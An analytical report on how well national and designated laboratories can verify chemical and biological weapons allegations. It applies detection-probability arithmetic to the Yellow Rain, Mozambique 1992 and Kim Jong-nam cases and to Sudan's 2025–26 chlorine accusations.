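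Better instruments would solve only part of the problem. Some laboratories failed to extract enough DNA from blood or soil, or used incomplete databases for comparison. Others produced a correct genome but lacked the expertise to notice what was important in it.

RefBio's scores may also be higher than they would be in a real investigation, because until 2025 the organisers told participants which agent to look for. From 2026 they will not, which will put participants in a position closer to that of a laboratory receiving a sample from an unexplained outbreak. The samples are already difficult in other ways. In the toxin exercise, the share of correct results fell to 80% for toxins in simulated stomach juice, which is about as acidic as real stomach juice.

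### The laboratories nobody tests

All these figures come from laboratories that volunteered. In 2024, 62 laboratories from 40 states took part in the OPCW's tests and exercises, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. About 150 CWC parties had no participating laboratory.

Governments nominate laboratories that they expect to do reasonably well, so the average result is a poor guide to laboratories in a country that has never entered one. Slovakia's laboratory earned an A without being designated, which suggests that an untested laboratory may be good too. But headquarters has no evidence that it is, and has to judge the data case by case when such a laboratory reports a finding.

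The UNSGM's list of laboratories is longer but less informative. It had 102 laboratories in July 2026, up from 97 in December 2025, according to *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), UNODA's newsletter for people on the roster. The roster also had 649 experts qualified to go on a mission and 139 consultants. In an earlier issue, UNODA named Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific as underrepresented regions.

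Nominated laboratories do not have to pass a test, and UNODA's yearly call-out exercise only checks whether experts and laboratories respond and are available. Even if all 30 participants in the RefBio plague exercise had been on the roster, they would make up less than a third of today's total.

Spiez Laboratory notes that participation in exercises helps UNODA and its consultants choose a suitable laboratory for a mission. Few of the nominated laboratories specialise in diseases that affect only animals or plants, so coverage is uneven by subject as well as by region.

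### How much a laboratory's weakness matters

An investigation's reliability is described by its sensitivity, the chance that it detects a violation that took place, and its specificity, the chance that it reports no violation when none took place. A laboratory has its own sensitivity and specificity, but the whole investigation can be less reliable because evidence may disappear before it reaches the laboratory.

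For a violation to be detected, three things have to go right. Investigators must reach the right place, traces must still be present in what they collect, and the laboratory must identify them. The overall sensitivity is the product of the three chances:

overall sensitivity = access × survival of traces × laboratory sensitivity

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The survival figure, for instance, is the chance that traces remain in the samples, given that the investigators reached the site.

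In an invented example, a headquarters puts the probability that an attack happened at 50% before seeing any results (its prior probability). The investigation has a specificity of 99%. Access and survival each have a probability of 0.5, and the laboratory's sensitivity is 0.60, so the overall sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.15.

If 100 of 200 such allegations are true, investigators detect 15 of the true ones and miss 85. They raise one false alarm among the 100 false allegations and report nothing for the other 99. They therefore report "nothing found" 184 times, and an attack did happen in 85 of those cases, or 46%. The probability before the investigation was 50%, so headquarters learns almost nothing from a negative result.

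Suppose the state then sends its samples to an excellent laboratory, with a sensitivity of 0.95, instead of a mediocre one. The overall sensitivity rises to about 0.24, but the probability of an attack after a negative result barely changes, falling to 44%.

The better laboratory makes a difference if the earlier steps go well. With access and survival at 0.9 each, it lowers the probability of an attack after a negative result from 34% to 19%. The table shows all four cases and the probability of an attack after a positive result.

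| Access and survival, each | Laboratory sensitivity | Overall sensitivity | Attack probability after a negative result | After a positive result, 99% specificity | After a positive result, 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 46% | 94% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 44% | 96% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 34% | 98% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 19% | 99% | 89% |

(The column for negative results assumes 99% specificity. At 90% each figure would be only one to three percentage points higher.)

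Getting to the site early helps more here than having a better laboratory. Raising access and survival from 0.5 to 0.9 while keeping the mediocre laboratory lowers the probability of a violation after a negative result from 46% to 34%, whereas improving only the laboratory lowers it to 44%. A state with little money and a site it can reach would therefore usually do better to spend first on people who can collect and preserve samples within hours. Another country can analyse the samples for it, but can't recover traces that have already disappeared.

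In practice, headquarters often knows something about access. If the report shows that the team reached the crater, the access figure becomes 1, and only survival and the laboratory remain uncertain. With survival still at 0.5, the probability after a negative result would be 41% with the mediocre laboratory and 35% with the excellent one. If the team never got near the crater, a negative result has no value, however good the laboratory is. This is another reason to require states to include in their national reports where the samples came from and how long after the event the team took them.

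A positive finding from a poorly equipped state should not lose much weight simply because the state would have missed most attacks. At 99% specificity, a positive result from even the weakest investigation in the table raises the probability of an attack from 50% to 94%. In 100 real attacks and 100 other cases, that investigation detects 15 of the attacks and raises one false alarm, so 15 of its 16 positive results are correct. Low sensitivity reduces the number of positive results, but each one is nearly as trustworthy as one from a much better investigation.

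These results depend on specificity. If it falls to 90%, the same investigation still finds 15 real attacks but raises ten false alarms, so only 15 of its 25 positive results, or 60%, are correct. The strongest investigation in the table does better, at 89%, but roughly one in nine of its positive results would now be wrong, which is a serious error rate for a finding that could lead to sanctions.

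The laboratories' test results suggest that specificity is usually high. In the RefBio toxin exercise, 98.4% of the negative results were right and 90% of the positive samples gave a positive result. With those figures, and access and survival at 0.5 each, the probability of an attack would be 93% after a positive result and 44% after a negative one. The saxitoxin trial is more worrying, since false alarms from one or two laboratories in 25 correspond to a specificity of 92% to 96%. (That counts a laboratory's whole set of samples as a single result, so it isn't strictly comparable with the RefBio figure.)

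A laboratory can only identify what is in the container. If someone accidentally contaminated or deliberately spiked the sample, even a perfect laboratory will report a substance that did not come from an attack. The substance may also have an innocent source, since two of the seven chemicals in the OPCW's test, thiodiglycol and triethanolamine, have ordinary industrial uses. Suppose that in one false allegation in 20 the sample contains the suspicious substance anyway. A laboratory with 99% specificity would then produce a false alarm in about 6% of false allegations instead of 1%. If the probabilities of access and survival are 0.5 each, the probability of an attack after a positive result would fall from 96% to about 80%.

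A second laboratory helps when the two laboratories' errors are independent, as mistakes in one laboratory's instruments or procedures usually are. If each raises a false alarm one time in ten, both would do so only one time in 100. A second laboratory doesn't help with contamination at the site, because both would find the same contaminant. Only control samples from nearby ground, sealed containers and honest records protect against contamination, and they have to come from whoever reached the site first.

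The prior probability matters too, and two governments may reasonably disagree about it. The example started from even odds. A headquarters that considered the allegation only 10% likely, perhaps because the accuser had made false claims before, would put the probability at 63% after a positive result from the weakest investigation, even with 99% specificity. With 90% specificity, the probability would rise only to 14%. A government that trusts the accuser and one that doesn't can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same laboratory report without either making an arithmetic error.

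This suggests that a state with few specialists would do better to start with blanks, control samples and a duplicate for another laboratory. These cost far less than a more sensitive instrument, and they protect the kind of finding that even a weak investigation can make convincingly. The instrument would let the state's laboratory detect fainter traces, which becomes worth having once samples arrive quickly and in good condition.

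## What happened in past cases where local laboratories were scarce?

In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of poisoning villagers in Southeast Asia, where nobody had collected proper control samples. Scientists were still arguing about the evidence more than 25 years later. In Mozambique in 1992, several foreign teams examined the same soldiers and disagreed about whether a chemical weapon had injured them. In Malaysia in 2017, by contrast, a government laboratory identified a nerve agent within 11 days.

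### Laos and Cambodia, from the late 1970s

After the communist victory in Laos in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight on the American side. Refugees who reached Thailand described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain and caused vomiting, bleeding and death. Khmer Rouge and other fighters in Cambodia made similar claims about the Vietnamese army. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had found three mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce, in physical evidence from the region. He said the toxins did not occur there naturally. Two US reports in 1982 listed about 400 alleged attacks.

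Nobody could test these claims at the sites of the alleged attacks. No Western observer had seen an attack, and Laos and Vietnam refused to admit United Nations investigators. The evidence was what refugees carried out, such as spotted leaves, bark and yellow scrapings. According to Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, the trek from Laos took about two weeks over mountains, and the most seriously injured could not make it.

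American laboratories then analyzed the samples. Nearly all the toxin results behind the US charge came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota (Meselson and Robinson 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). A second laboratory, at Rutgers University, found toxins in a sample that an ABC News team had brought home.

The Minnesota laboratory's highest reading came from yellow material that a plane had allegedly sprayed near Phu Bia, a mountain in Laos, in March 1981. The sample arrived seven months later, and the laboratory reported 143 parts per million of T-2, one of a family of mycotoxins called trichothecenes. The US Army's chemical laboratory and Porton Down in Britain tested portions of the same sample and found no T-2, although they should have been able to detect a few parts per million. The Army tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, and Porton Down tested about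 50, along with 20 samples of blood, urine or tissue. Neither found trichothecenes in any of them, and Swedish and French defence laboratories found none in the samples they tested.

Defenders of the charge argued that the toxins had decayed before the second round of tests. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. But such rapid decay is hard to reconcile with the Phu Bia sample, which still contained a large amount of T-2 when it reached Minnesota after seven months.

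Contamination is a more likely explanation. In the previous four years, the Minnesota laboratory had published more than 20 papers on work using substantial amounts of trichothecenes, so traces could have remained on its equipment. The Army and Porton Down both found that they needed new glassware for every analysis.

The blood results are also doubtful because refugees from Laos usually gave blood weeks after the alleged attack. When US Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2, they found that HT-2, the substance T-2 turns into, was a useful sign of poisoning in blood for only about six hours. A genuine positive would therefore suggest a more recent exposure, perhaps from mouldy food.

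Food was a possible source of the toxins. Canadian scientists found trichothecenes in the blood of five out of 270 Thais who had not reported any attack. Sharon Watson, the US military toxicologist who had first proposed the mycotoxin theory, objected that these were soldiers in Bangkok who ate refrigerated food, on which the moulds could grow, and that Hmong villagers had no refrigerators. She may have been right, but her objection shows that nobody knew what was normal in the villagers' blood.

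The two most detailed later studies disagree even about the American control samples. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 internal US military report that identified 146 people as controls and listed 24 of them as positive. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, drew on 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They report that laboratories analysed samples from 146 alleged victims, that 26 were positive, and that every control was negative. Both accounts give the number 146, so one pair of researchers may have misread which people the documents describe.

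If both counts were correct and described different people, the test would have been positive for 18% of the alleged victims and 16% of the controls. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of exposure would then raise that estimate to only 52% after a positive result. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the samples no longer exist.

The most damaging evidence against the US accusation was that the yellow material was mostly pollen. A scientist at Porton Down saw this under a microscope in January 1982, and scientists in Australia, Thailand and Canada soon found the same. US officials responded that the weapon's makers had added pollen to help the toxins lodge in people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on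 a single leaf, which would be strange for material made in a Soviet factory.

When Meselson and a colleague described the spots to Thomas Seeley, who studied wild honeybees, he concluded that they were bee droppings. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, watched bees near Chiang Mai fly almost out of sight and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

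Chinese scientists had already solved the same puzzle. In 1976 yellow drops fell in Jiangsu province, and some villagers thought aircraft were spraying poison. Researchers from Nanjing University found that the drops contained pollen from local plants and attributed them to bees. They published their findings in 1977, but Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983. The Chinese researchers could do this work without advanced instruments because they could visit the villages and knew the local plants.

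Bee droppings explain the yellow spots, but not the illnesses. Meselson and Robinson attribute those to disease, smoke, blast injuries and possibly tear gas, and the remaining reports to poor interviewing. In 1979, interpreters for a US Army team selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. Barss, in *Epidemic Field Investigation*, instead recommends interviewing everyone concerned, ill or not, or at least a random sample.

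A joint team from the US State and Defense Departments began re-interviewing refugees in November 1983. One man had earlier described seeing attacks on a village "with his own eyes", but now said he had heard about them from others. Three families who had lived ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. In 1985 the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion.

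Katz and Singer reject this reading. They consider the testimony from before 1983 more reliable, because refugees later learned that victims might receive favourable treatment. They scored 12 types of evidence against three explanations, and deliberate attacks averaged 7.6 out of 10, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3.0. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemicals or toxins, but could not say which, and conceded that a definitive judgement was impossible. They also object that the bee theory does not explain refugees' reports of other colours or the 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan.

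These objections are reasonable, but the scoring is less convincing. Some types of evidence overlap, since the data on attacks came partly from refugee interviews, which were also scored separately. The paper emphasizes that refugees' reports matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flights, more than 60% of the time. But a match means little if a witness can't date an attack to within a few months and military aircraft often fly over the area.

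Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Meselson had helped to develop the bee explanation and Katz was a consultant to the State Department. In *Ignorance as Bias*, Hillmer and Yang (2017) criticise how a 2012 radio programme treated the subject. There is strong evidence that the yellow material was bee droppings and only weak evidence for trichothecenes. The use of some other chemical is harder to rule out, because investigators never saw the sites of the alleged attacks.

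The UN's experts had to work under the same restriction. They interviewed refugees in Pakistan and Thailand and finished in late 1982. *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982), a U.S. State Department cable, reproduces their conclusion that most of their samples contained no detectable chemical agent. One sample contained carbofuran, a pesticide, mixed with sand, and was probably a commercial product.

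Two Hmong refugees told the experts that yellow powder had fallen on them two weeks earlier. Their skin condition turned out to be a fungal infection at least three months old, and tests found no trichothecenes in their blood. But the tests' detection limit was about 10 to 100 parts per billion, and some of the Minnesota laboratory's positive results were lower than that.

The experts also judged that the methods other laboratories had described for detecting trichothecenes were adequate, but a written description cannot show whether contaminated glassware affected the results. The group concluded that it "could not state that these allegations had been proven", but that it could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

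Access was the weakest step, because investigators could not search for munitions, collect samples or check witnesses' accounts in Laos or Cambodia. But the United States could have avoided the mistakes in analysis. It had the first yellow samples in 1979, and could have examined them under a microscope and had a second laboratory test them before Haig's speech.

### Mozambique, 1992

On 16 January 1992, about 380 Mozambican government soldiers walked through a deserted base near the South African border that belonged to Renamo, the rebel movement they were fighting in a civil war. Soon afterwards, something exploded above them and produced dark smoke. About 15 minutes later, men began to complain of feeling ill. They described great heat, thirst and chest pain, and many became too weak to walk. Some were confused, and soldiers fired their rifles at random.

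Medical staff later noticed that casualties had dilated pupils. The authorities counted 28 men in hospital and 38 missing, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General* (1992).

The government made its accusation on 23 January in a communiqué that its ambassador sent to the UN (Afonso, 1992). The communiqué mentioned a light aircraft flying over the fighting. Renamo denied the accusation. *'Chemical attack' in battle near to SA border* (1992), a press report, noted that peace talks in Rome were about to resume and that the story could help the government.

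The soldiers were treated in Maputo, the capital, but the laboratory results in the UN report all came from Europe. South African doctors, some of them military, took samples in Maputo in late January. They were not ideal investigators, because the explosion had happened beside South Africa's border. Swedish defence researchers followed from 5 to 11 February, and a British specialist also investigated at Mozambique's request. The South African History Archive's *CBWTRC 78-112File 2 of 2* also lists a German report.

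The UN mission was slower. Mozambique asked the Secretary-General for a team on 27 January, but he asked for more information and waited for the Swedish team's preliminary results. Mozambique repeated its request on 13 March, and the team arrived on 23 March, 67 days after the explosion and 56 days after the first request. Mozambique's lack of laboratories explains little of this delay. The UN was also not new to such work. As Barss notes, it had investigated several allegations of chemical warfare during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s.

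The UN appointed three experts, from Sweden, Switzerland and Britain. The Swede and the Briton had already investigated the incident for Mozambique. This gave the UN team evidence from much closer to the event, but two of its three members might already have formed an opinion. The UN report states their earlier involvement.

Two members of the team travelled to the site by helicopter and armoured vehicle. Two soldiers who said they had been present showed them the spot, which was further south than the team had expected. The team members stayed for only an hour and a half because of reported activity in the area. They left with 21 samples of soil, plants, rifle slings and similar material.

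Laboratories in Sweden, Switzerland and Britain divided the samples and found no chemical agent. They looked mainly for BZ, a drug that disables people by causing confusion, and Porton Down, the British laboratory, screened for 20 chemical weapon agents in all. Its most sensitive method could detect 200 picograms (0.2 billionths of a gram) of BZ. Porton Down also found an insecticide in control soil from the garden of the British embassy in Maputo, which showed that its method could detect an unexpected chemical. But the team knew very little about the site, and soil from a city garden could not show what was normally present there.

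These laboratories were excellent, but their negative result is weak evidence that no attack took place. Suppose the team had a 90% chance of being in the right place, a 5% chance that any agent had survived there for ten weeks, and a 95% chance of finding what had survived. The investigation would have detected about 4% of real attacks. Someone who initially put the probability of an attack at 50% would still put it at 49% after the negative result. The 5% is a guess, but the experts warned that traces might no longer be detectable.

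The symptoms did not settle the question either. An atropine-like agent such as BZ causes dry mouth, dilated pupils and confusion. The experts found the casualties' condition consistent with either such an agent or severe heat stress, and noted that the agent would make a soldier more vulnerable to heat. They thought it improbable that anyone would plan a chemical attack with a single round, but could not rule out that a small dose had been enough, given the climate and the soldiers' limited water.

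Barss advises investigators to compare how often people with different exposures fall ill, which might have helped here even without a laboratory. If smoke from the explosion had poisoned the soldiers, those downwind should have fallen ill more often than the others, whereas heat and thirst would have affected the whole force more evenly. But the soldiers disagreed about which company had been on which side when the explosion happened. The comparison would have required someone to record their positions within a few days, while they still remembered clearly.

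The separate investigations did not reach a common conclusion. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later described them as inconclusive. It noted one exception, a British scientist who believed a chemical agent had affected the troops. If he was the British member of the UN team, he also signed the team's more cautious report, which all three of its experts agreed on.

The Commission heard a claim that South African forces had launched the attack as a training exercise, but its investigators could not confirm or refute it. According to Mozambique History Net's *Dossier MZ-0020*, the surgeon-general of the South African military gave a "categorical assurance" in 1994 that it had never had a chemical weapons capability. The Commission's hearings on Project Coast, the country's secret chemical and biological programme, made that assurance hard to believe but did not show what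 had exploded above the soldiers.

Delay was the greatest weakness in the Mozambique investigation. Casualties reached hospital between 18 and 27 January, and staff with sealed tubes, a freezer and a record of each sample could have preserved blood and urine for a foreign laboratory. Some patients might have arrived too late for this to work, since the body breaks down atropine-like drugs fairly quickly. But the samples would have given the laboratories something better to test than soil left in the open for ten weeks.

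### Malaysia, 2017

On 13 February 2017 two women smeared a liquid on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. He sought help from airport staff and died on the way to hospital. Pathologists did an autopsy two days later, although North Korean diplomats objected and demanded the body. On 24 February the Malaysian police announced that the government's Department of Chemistry had identified the nerve agent VX on swabs from his eye and face.

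The department was not an OPCW-designated laboratory and later got only a C in the 2025–26 proficiency test, but its samples were much easier to analyse than the refugees' leaves or Mozambican soil that other laboratories tested. The chemists had the victim's body within hours and knew to swab his face, which the poison had touched. VX also evaporates slowly, and laboratories can look up its chemical signature. In the yellow rain case, by contrast, analysts were looking for parts per million or billion of substances that moulds also make, and nobody had shown that a weapon contained them.

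Malaysia also had a functioning police force, a hospital and airport cameras that recorded the attack. Officers could keep custody of the samples from the start, and the date of the attack did not depend on witnesses' memories. It also mattered that the government controlled the body. Chemists already had their samples when it handed the body over to North Korea at the end of March, during a dispute in which North Korea had barred Malaysians there from leaving.

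North Korea rejected the finding and suggested Kim had died of a heart attack. Malaysia tried the two women, who said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. Several North Korean suspects had left the country on the day of the killing. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one woman in March 2019, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and went free that May. In 2018 the United States formally determined that the North Korean government had used VX to kill Kim.

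Malaysia's weakest step was sampling at the airport. The authorities did not sweep the terminal for VX until about two weeks after the killing, and passengers kept using it in the meantime. They found no hazard by then. The delay made little difference to the case because the evidence had come from the victim's face, but it could have been serious for anyone who had touched a contaminated surface.

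### How far the cases can be compared

| | Laos and Cambodia | Mozambique | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state's position | Accused, refused access | Alleged victim, asked for help | Neither victim nor accused |
| Who took the key samples | Refugees | Several foreign teams | Malaysian authorities |
| When | Often weeks before they reached investigators | Site samples after about ten weeks | Within days |
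| Result | Disputed toxins, then pollen | No agent found, ambiguous symptoms | VX |
| Weakest step | Access | Time | Sampling of the airport |

These cases do not establish that a national laboratory made the difference. One might have helped in Mozambique, where the casualties were in the capital and the government wanted an investigation. It would have achieved little in Laos, where the accused government controlled the territory. Malaysia's case was easier in almost every respect, so its success does not show how its chemists would have coped with samples from a battlefield.

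We also cannot tell from these cases how often weak investigations reach the wrong conclusion, because nobody knows what really happened in Mozambique or in parts of the yellow rain case. Three famous cases are also a poor basis for an estimate. If a village nurse suspected a chemical attack and nobody took samples, the case would probably have left no record to study.

When the evidence is inconclusive, governments still have to decide how much proof they need. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992), a comment on Barss's article, points out that loosening the standard of proof lets fewer violators escape but condemns some innocent states. In the yellow rain case, Britain, Canada and France publicly supported the American charge, Australia expressed doubts, and most of the other countries that had investigated kept their findings private.

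## Can a state with few laboratories investigate an accusation against itself?

A government with few laboratories can investigate itself credibly if it preserves the evidence and lets outsiders check its work. Sudan's national committee says it has found no evidence that the army used chemical weapons, but it has given other governments too little information to judge whether its investigation could have found any.

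### The accusation and the first answers

On 16 January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, Sudan's army chief and de facto head of state, alleging that his army had used chemical weapons. It published no evidence, according to *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026). The United States made its formal determination on 24 April, which led in late June to sanctions including a ban on arms sales and the suspension of most American aid.

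In May 2025 Burhan, who commands the accused army, set up the national committee to investigate it and said the committee was to report "immediately" (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). SUNA, the state news agency, names the committee's chair, Ambassador Idris Ismail, but no other member, so its readers cannot tell whether the committee includes a chemist, a doctor or a serving officer.

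In June, Mauritania, Chad and Benin, supported by Guinea-Bissau, asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX of the CWC. The OPCW forwarded the requests on 17 June and circulated Sudan's answers on 23 June, according to its *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). Sudan met the treaty's 10-day limit. But in July its delegation told the Council that the committee would investigate once it had the necessary technical information from Washington, according to allAfrica's *Le pays réaffirme son engagement envers la Convention*. The June answers can hardly have been based on the committee's work.

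Other governments were willing to wait. At the same session, the United States (2025) welcomed the committee and said it looked forward to its conclusions.

Sudan had good reason to ask for more information, because the accusation was vague. Even in November 2025, the United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* said only that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, without naming the chemical, places or dates.

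By then, however, journalists had supplied those details. The broadcaster France 24, working with C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported that the army had dropped barrels of chlorine near the Al-Jaili oil refinery on 5 and 13 September 2024. Kimball dates the investigation to 29 October 2025. Flatoff, writing later in the same magazine, puts it in November but refers readers to Kimball's article, so October is the better-supported date. Flatoff also writes that the first sanctions followed the investigation, although they had taken effect four months earlier. From October 2025, the committee had a place and two dates to check, regardless of what Washington was withholding.

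### What the committee did

The committee's interim report reached the Executive Council in July 2026, 14 months after Burhan had asked for an immediate one. The committee found no material, technical or documentary evidence of chemical weapons "in the locations examined". The passage that Flatoff quotes lists its methods as reviewing information, inspecting sites, interviewing people and making observations, and does not mention taking samples or sending them to a laboratory. The committee would have had good reason to mention clean laboratory results, so the omission suggests that it had none.

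Sudan's health ministry reported around the start of September 2025 that field tests, health surveillance and medical reports showed no chemical or radioactive contamination in Khartoum state, according to AFP's *Sudan says no evidence of chemical weapons use in Khartoum* (2025). SUNA later described the finding as covering the whole country and said the ministry had used equipment approved by the IAEA and the OPCW.

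The main problem is timing, which good equipment doesn't solve. The ministry began its measurements in April 2025, after the army had retaken the capital and about seven months after the alleged attacks at Al-Jaili. A chlorine detector measures the gas in the air at that moment, and a radiation meter does not detect chlorine. The ministry also reported no unusual deaths or outbreaks of poisoning, but the Rapid Support Forces, the army's opponents, held the refinery area in September 2024, so the government's doctors may never have seen any patients.

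Sudan had little laboratory capacity, and the war damaged what it had. No African laboratory was on the OPCW's March 2026 list for environmental samples, so Sudan would have had to send soil abroad to get a result that other governments would readily accept. In April 2023 the World Health Organization warned that fighters had occupied the national public health laboratory in Khartoum and forced out its technicians. That laboratory handled mainly disease samples, so losing it would have hurt medical record-keeping and blood storage more than soil analysis.

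It is unclear whether anyone has analysed a sample from the alleged attack sites. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026) reports that in late June 2026 Sudan's envoy to the United Nations, Al-Harith Idriss, said an American team had inspected four sites and collected samples. The United States told the OPCW in July that it had sent no investigators to Sudan. Later that month Sudan's foreign ministry complained that Washington had never responded to its invitations to send experts. The envoy may have been describing a different kind of visit, but neither government has published a result, a list of sites or a chain-of-custody record that would settle the matter.

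### What chlorine leaves behind

Chlorine attacks are among the hardest chemical attacks to prove after a delay. The gas is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so it collects in basements and craters, but in the open it usually disperses within hours, and heat speeds this up. Chlorine reacts with moisture to form acids, which eventually leave chloride, a component of table salt. Soil already contains chloride, and dry soils often contain a lot. Finding chloride a year later therefore cannot show that anyone released chlorine gas.

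Some of the gas reacts with organic material, such as the resin in wood, and forms chlorinated compounds that last longer. After the 2018 attack on Douma, OPCW investigators found such compounds in wood from the buildings, which helped them conclude that the agent was probably chlorine. But they took their samples within weeks of the attack. At Al-Jaili, sun and rain would probably have removed most of these traces from leaves and topsoil by mid-2026, although sheltered timber might still hold some.

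Traces of a chlorine attack are also hard to identify at a refinery. Refineries commonly add chlorine to their cooling water, fires can produce chlorinated compounds, and the fighting left Al-Jaili heavily damaged. A positive sample would be weak evidence without control samples from parts of the refinery that the alleged barrels did not reach.

Blood tests are also of little use after so long, because the chemical signs of chlorine exposure disappear within days or weeks. Lung scarring can last for years, but smoke or infection can also cause it. Records from the time would be more useful. The Leader reported that two witnesses told former OPCW officials that about 20 refinery workers developed acute breathing problems and that some went to the refinery's clinic. A clinic register that showed a group of workers arriving within an hour or two with the same symptoms would be strong evidence,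 and reading it requires no laboratory.

Metal evidence also lasts. A gas cylinder may carry a serial number and a test date, and its dents and valve can show whether it fell from a height or burst. Sudan Tribune published an image, taken from the France 24 investigation, of an alleged chlorine barrel reportedly recovered near the refinery. If that barrel still exists, investigators could compare its markings with import papers. France 24 traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter, Chemtrade International Corporation, which said the Sudanese importer had promised to use it only to treat drinking water.

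In September 2026 The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents, photographs, videos and messages that appeared to show the army filling gas canisters, fitting them to munitions and testing them. Two former OPCW specialists examined the material and drew different conclusions, according to The National. Gareth Williams said that adapting canisters to disperse a toxic gas would itself breach the CWC. Lennie Phillips considered the material consistent with a chemical weapons programme but saw "insufficient information as to whether it had actually been used".

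Investigators who search late may still be able to prove that the army made chemical weapons, even if they can no longer connect a chemical to the place and time of an attack. The evidence they need, such as a workshop, altered cylinders, purchase records or people who worked there, can survive for years. The government can also remove it, and the September reports allege that the army tried to hide its programme.

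Investigators sometimes reach findings on old cases if somebody preserved the evidence. In January 2026 the OPCW circulated a report on an October 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita, Syria, according to its *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The team that wrote it could build on an earlier OPCW fact-finding mission, but no OPCW team has yet done comparable work in Sudan.

### The arguments on each side

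Sudan's strongest complaint is that it has not been shown the evidence. In July 2025 its delegation said that Washington had offered to provide data within weeks. A year later the foreign ministry said the United States had still supplied no physical or technical evidence. Washington says it shared its assessment with the Sudanese authorities. Both statements could be true if the assessment contained conclusions but not the data behind them.

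Sudan also argues that the United States bypassed the CWC's procedures. The United States could impose sanctions under its own law without going through the OPCW. But although it has demanded access for inspectors, it has not requested a challenge inspection, which would oblige Sudan to grant that access. It may not want to reveal its sources, or it may fear that inspectors would find nothing after so long and that Sudan would then claim to have been cleared. Chlorine's use in water treatment also helps Sudan's case, because about 17 million people there lack safe drinking water.

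The US government mainly argues that an accused government cannot clear itself. This would be right even if Sudan had excellent chemists, because Burhan has an interest in the result.

Some American demands assume that Sudan is guilty. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (March 2026), the United States asked Sudan to declare its production facilities and chemical munitions, and warned that it might reconsider its approach to Sudan's Council seat. Sudan cannot meet this demand if it has no such weapons, but it could admit inspectors whether or not it is guilty. In June, Washington imposed a second round of sanctions, effective 20 July, that includes export controls and a ban on flights to the United States by Sudanese government-owned airlines.

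On 23 July Sudan's foreign ministry said that it had never meant the committee to replace the OPCW and was ready to cooperate with the organisation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*. Formally, the two governments now agree that the OPCW should verify the facts. Others have reason to doubt Sudan, however, because it earlier rejected the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on the war, accusing it of bias against the army.

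Sudanese civilian groups want outsiders to investigate. Somoud, a pro-democracy alliance, called for an immediate OPCW investigation in November 2025. Its delegates later met Thomas Schieb, then the Executive Council's chair, and told him that some victims were receiving treatment abroad, according to Lebanon24's *السودان*. The Sudanese government would not control those patients' medical records, but Somoud is a political critic of the army, so somebody neutral would have to check its evidence. Schieb replied that a majority of the Council would have to approve a field team. He probably meant a mission ordered by the Council itself, since a challenge inspection does not need a majority in favour.

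African governments have taken a more moderate position. At the Council's session in October 2026, South Africa called for an impartial, evidence-based investigation and urged Sudan to continue its own inquiry and work with the OPCW's Secretariat, according to Sky News Arabia's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تضع السودان تحت المراقبة*. The European Union wanted Sudan to deal with the allegations urgently, objectively and transparently. Sudan lost its seat on the Council in November, but this is weak evidence that African governments had judged against it, because Rwanda lost its seat in the same election.

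Britain told the November Conference that Sudan should complete a "thorough, transparent, impartial and credible national investigation" and share the findings in full, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Ismail, the committee's chair, told critics that Sudan had given precise answers to every question. At the end of November, the other parties were still waiting for a final report.

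### Telling incapacity from unwillingness

Sudan has rarely said that it was unable to investigate. Its delegates asked in November 2026 for more technical assistance to countries in conflict, but its committee and its health ministry both say that they looked and found nothing. A government that reports a result should be able to explain how it reached it. If Sudan said that it could not test for chlorine, it would have to conclude that it does not know whether chlorine was used, which would be a respectable answer from a state with ruined laboratories.

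An outsider can learn most from acts that a poor but willing government could easily perform and an unwilling one would avoid. Several of these acts need almost no forensic capacity.

| Act | What it requires | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the committee's members, methods, sites and dates | A few officials | Interim report circulated, final report awaited |
| Preserve cylinders, workshops and clinic records | Guards and an inventory | SUNA and Flatoff mention no such step |
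| Account for imported chlorine | Import papers and waterworks' records | Sudan says its chlorine is for civilian use |
| Ask the OPCW formally for help | A letter | The OPCW has offered help and says it is ready if asked |
| Let inspectors choose the sites | Escorts and safe passage | Sudan says it is ready to cooperate |

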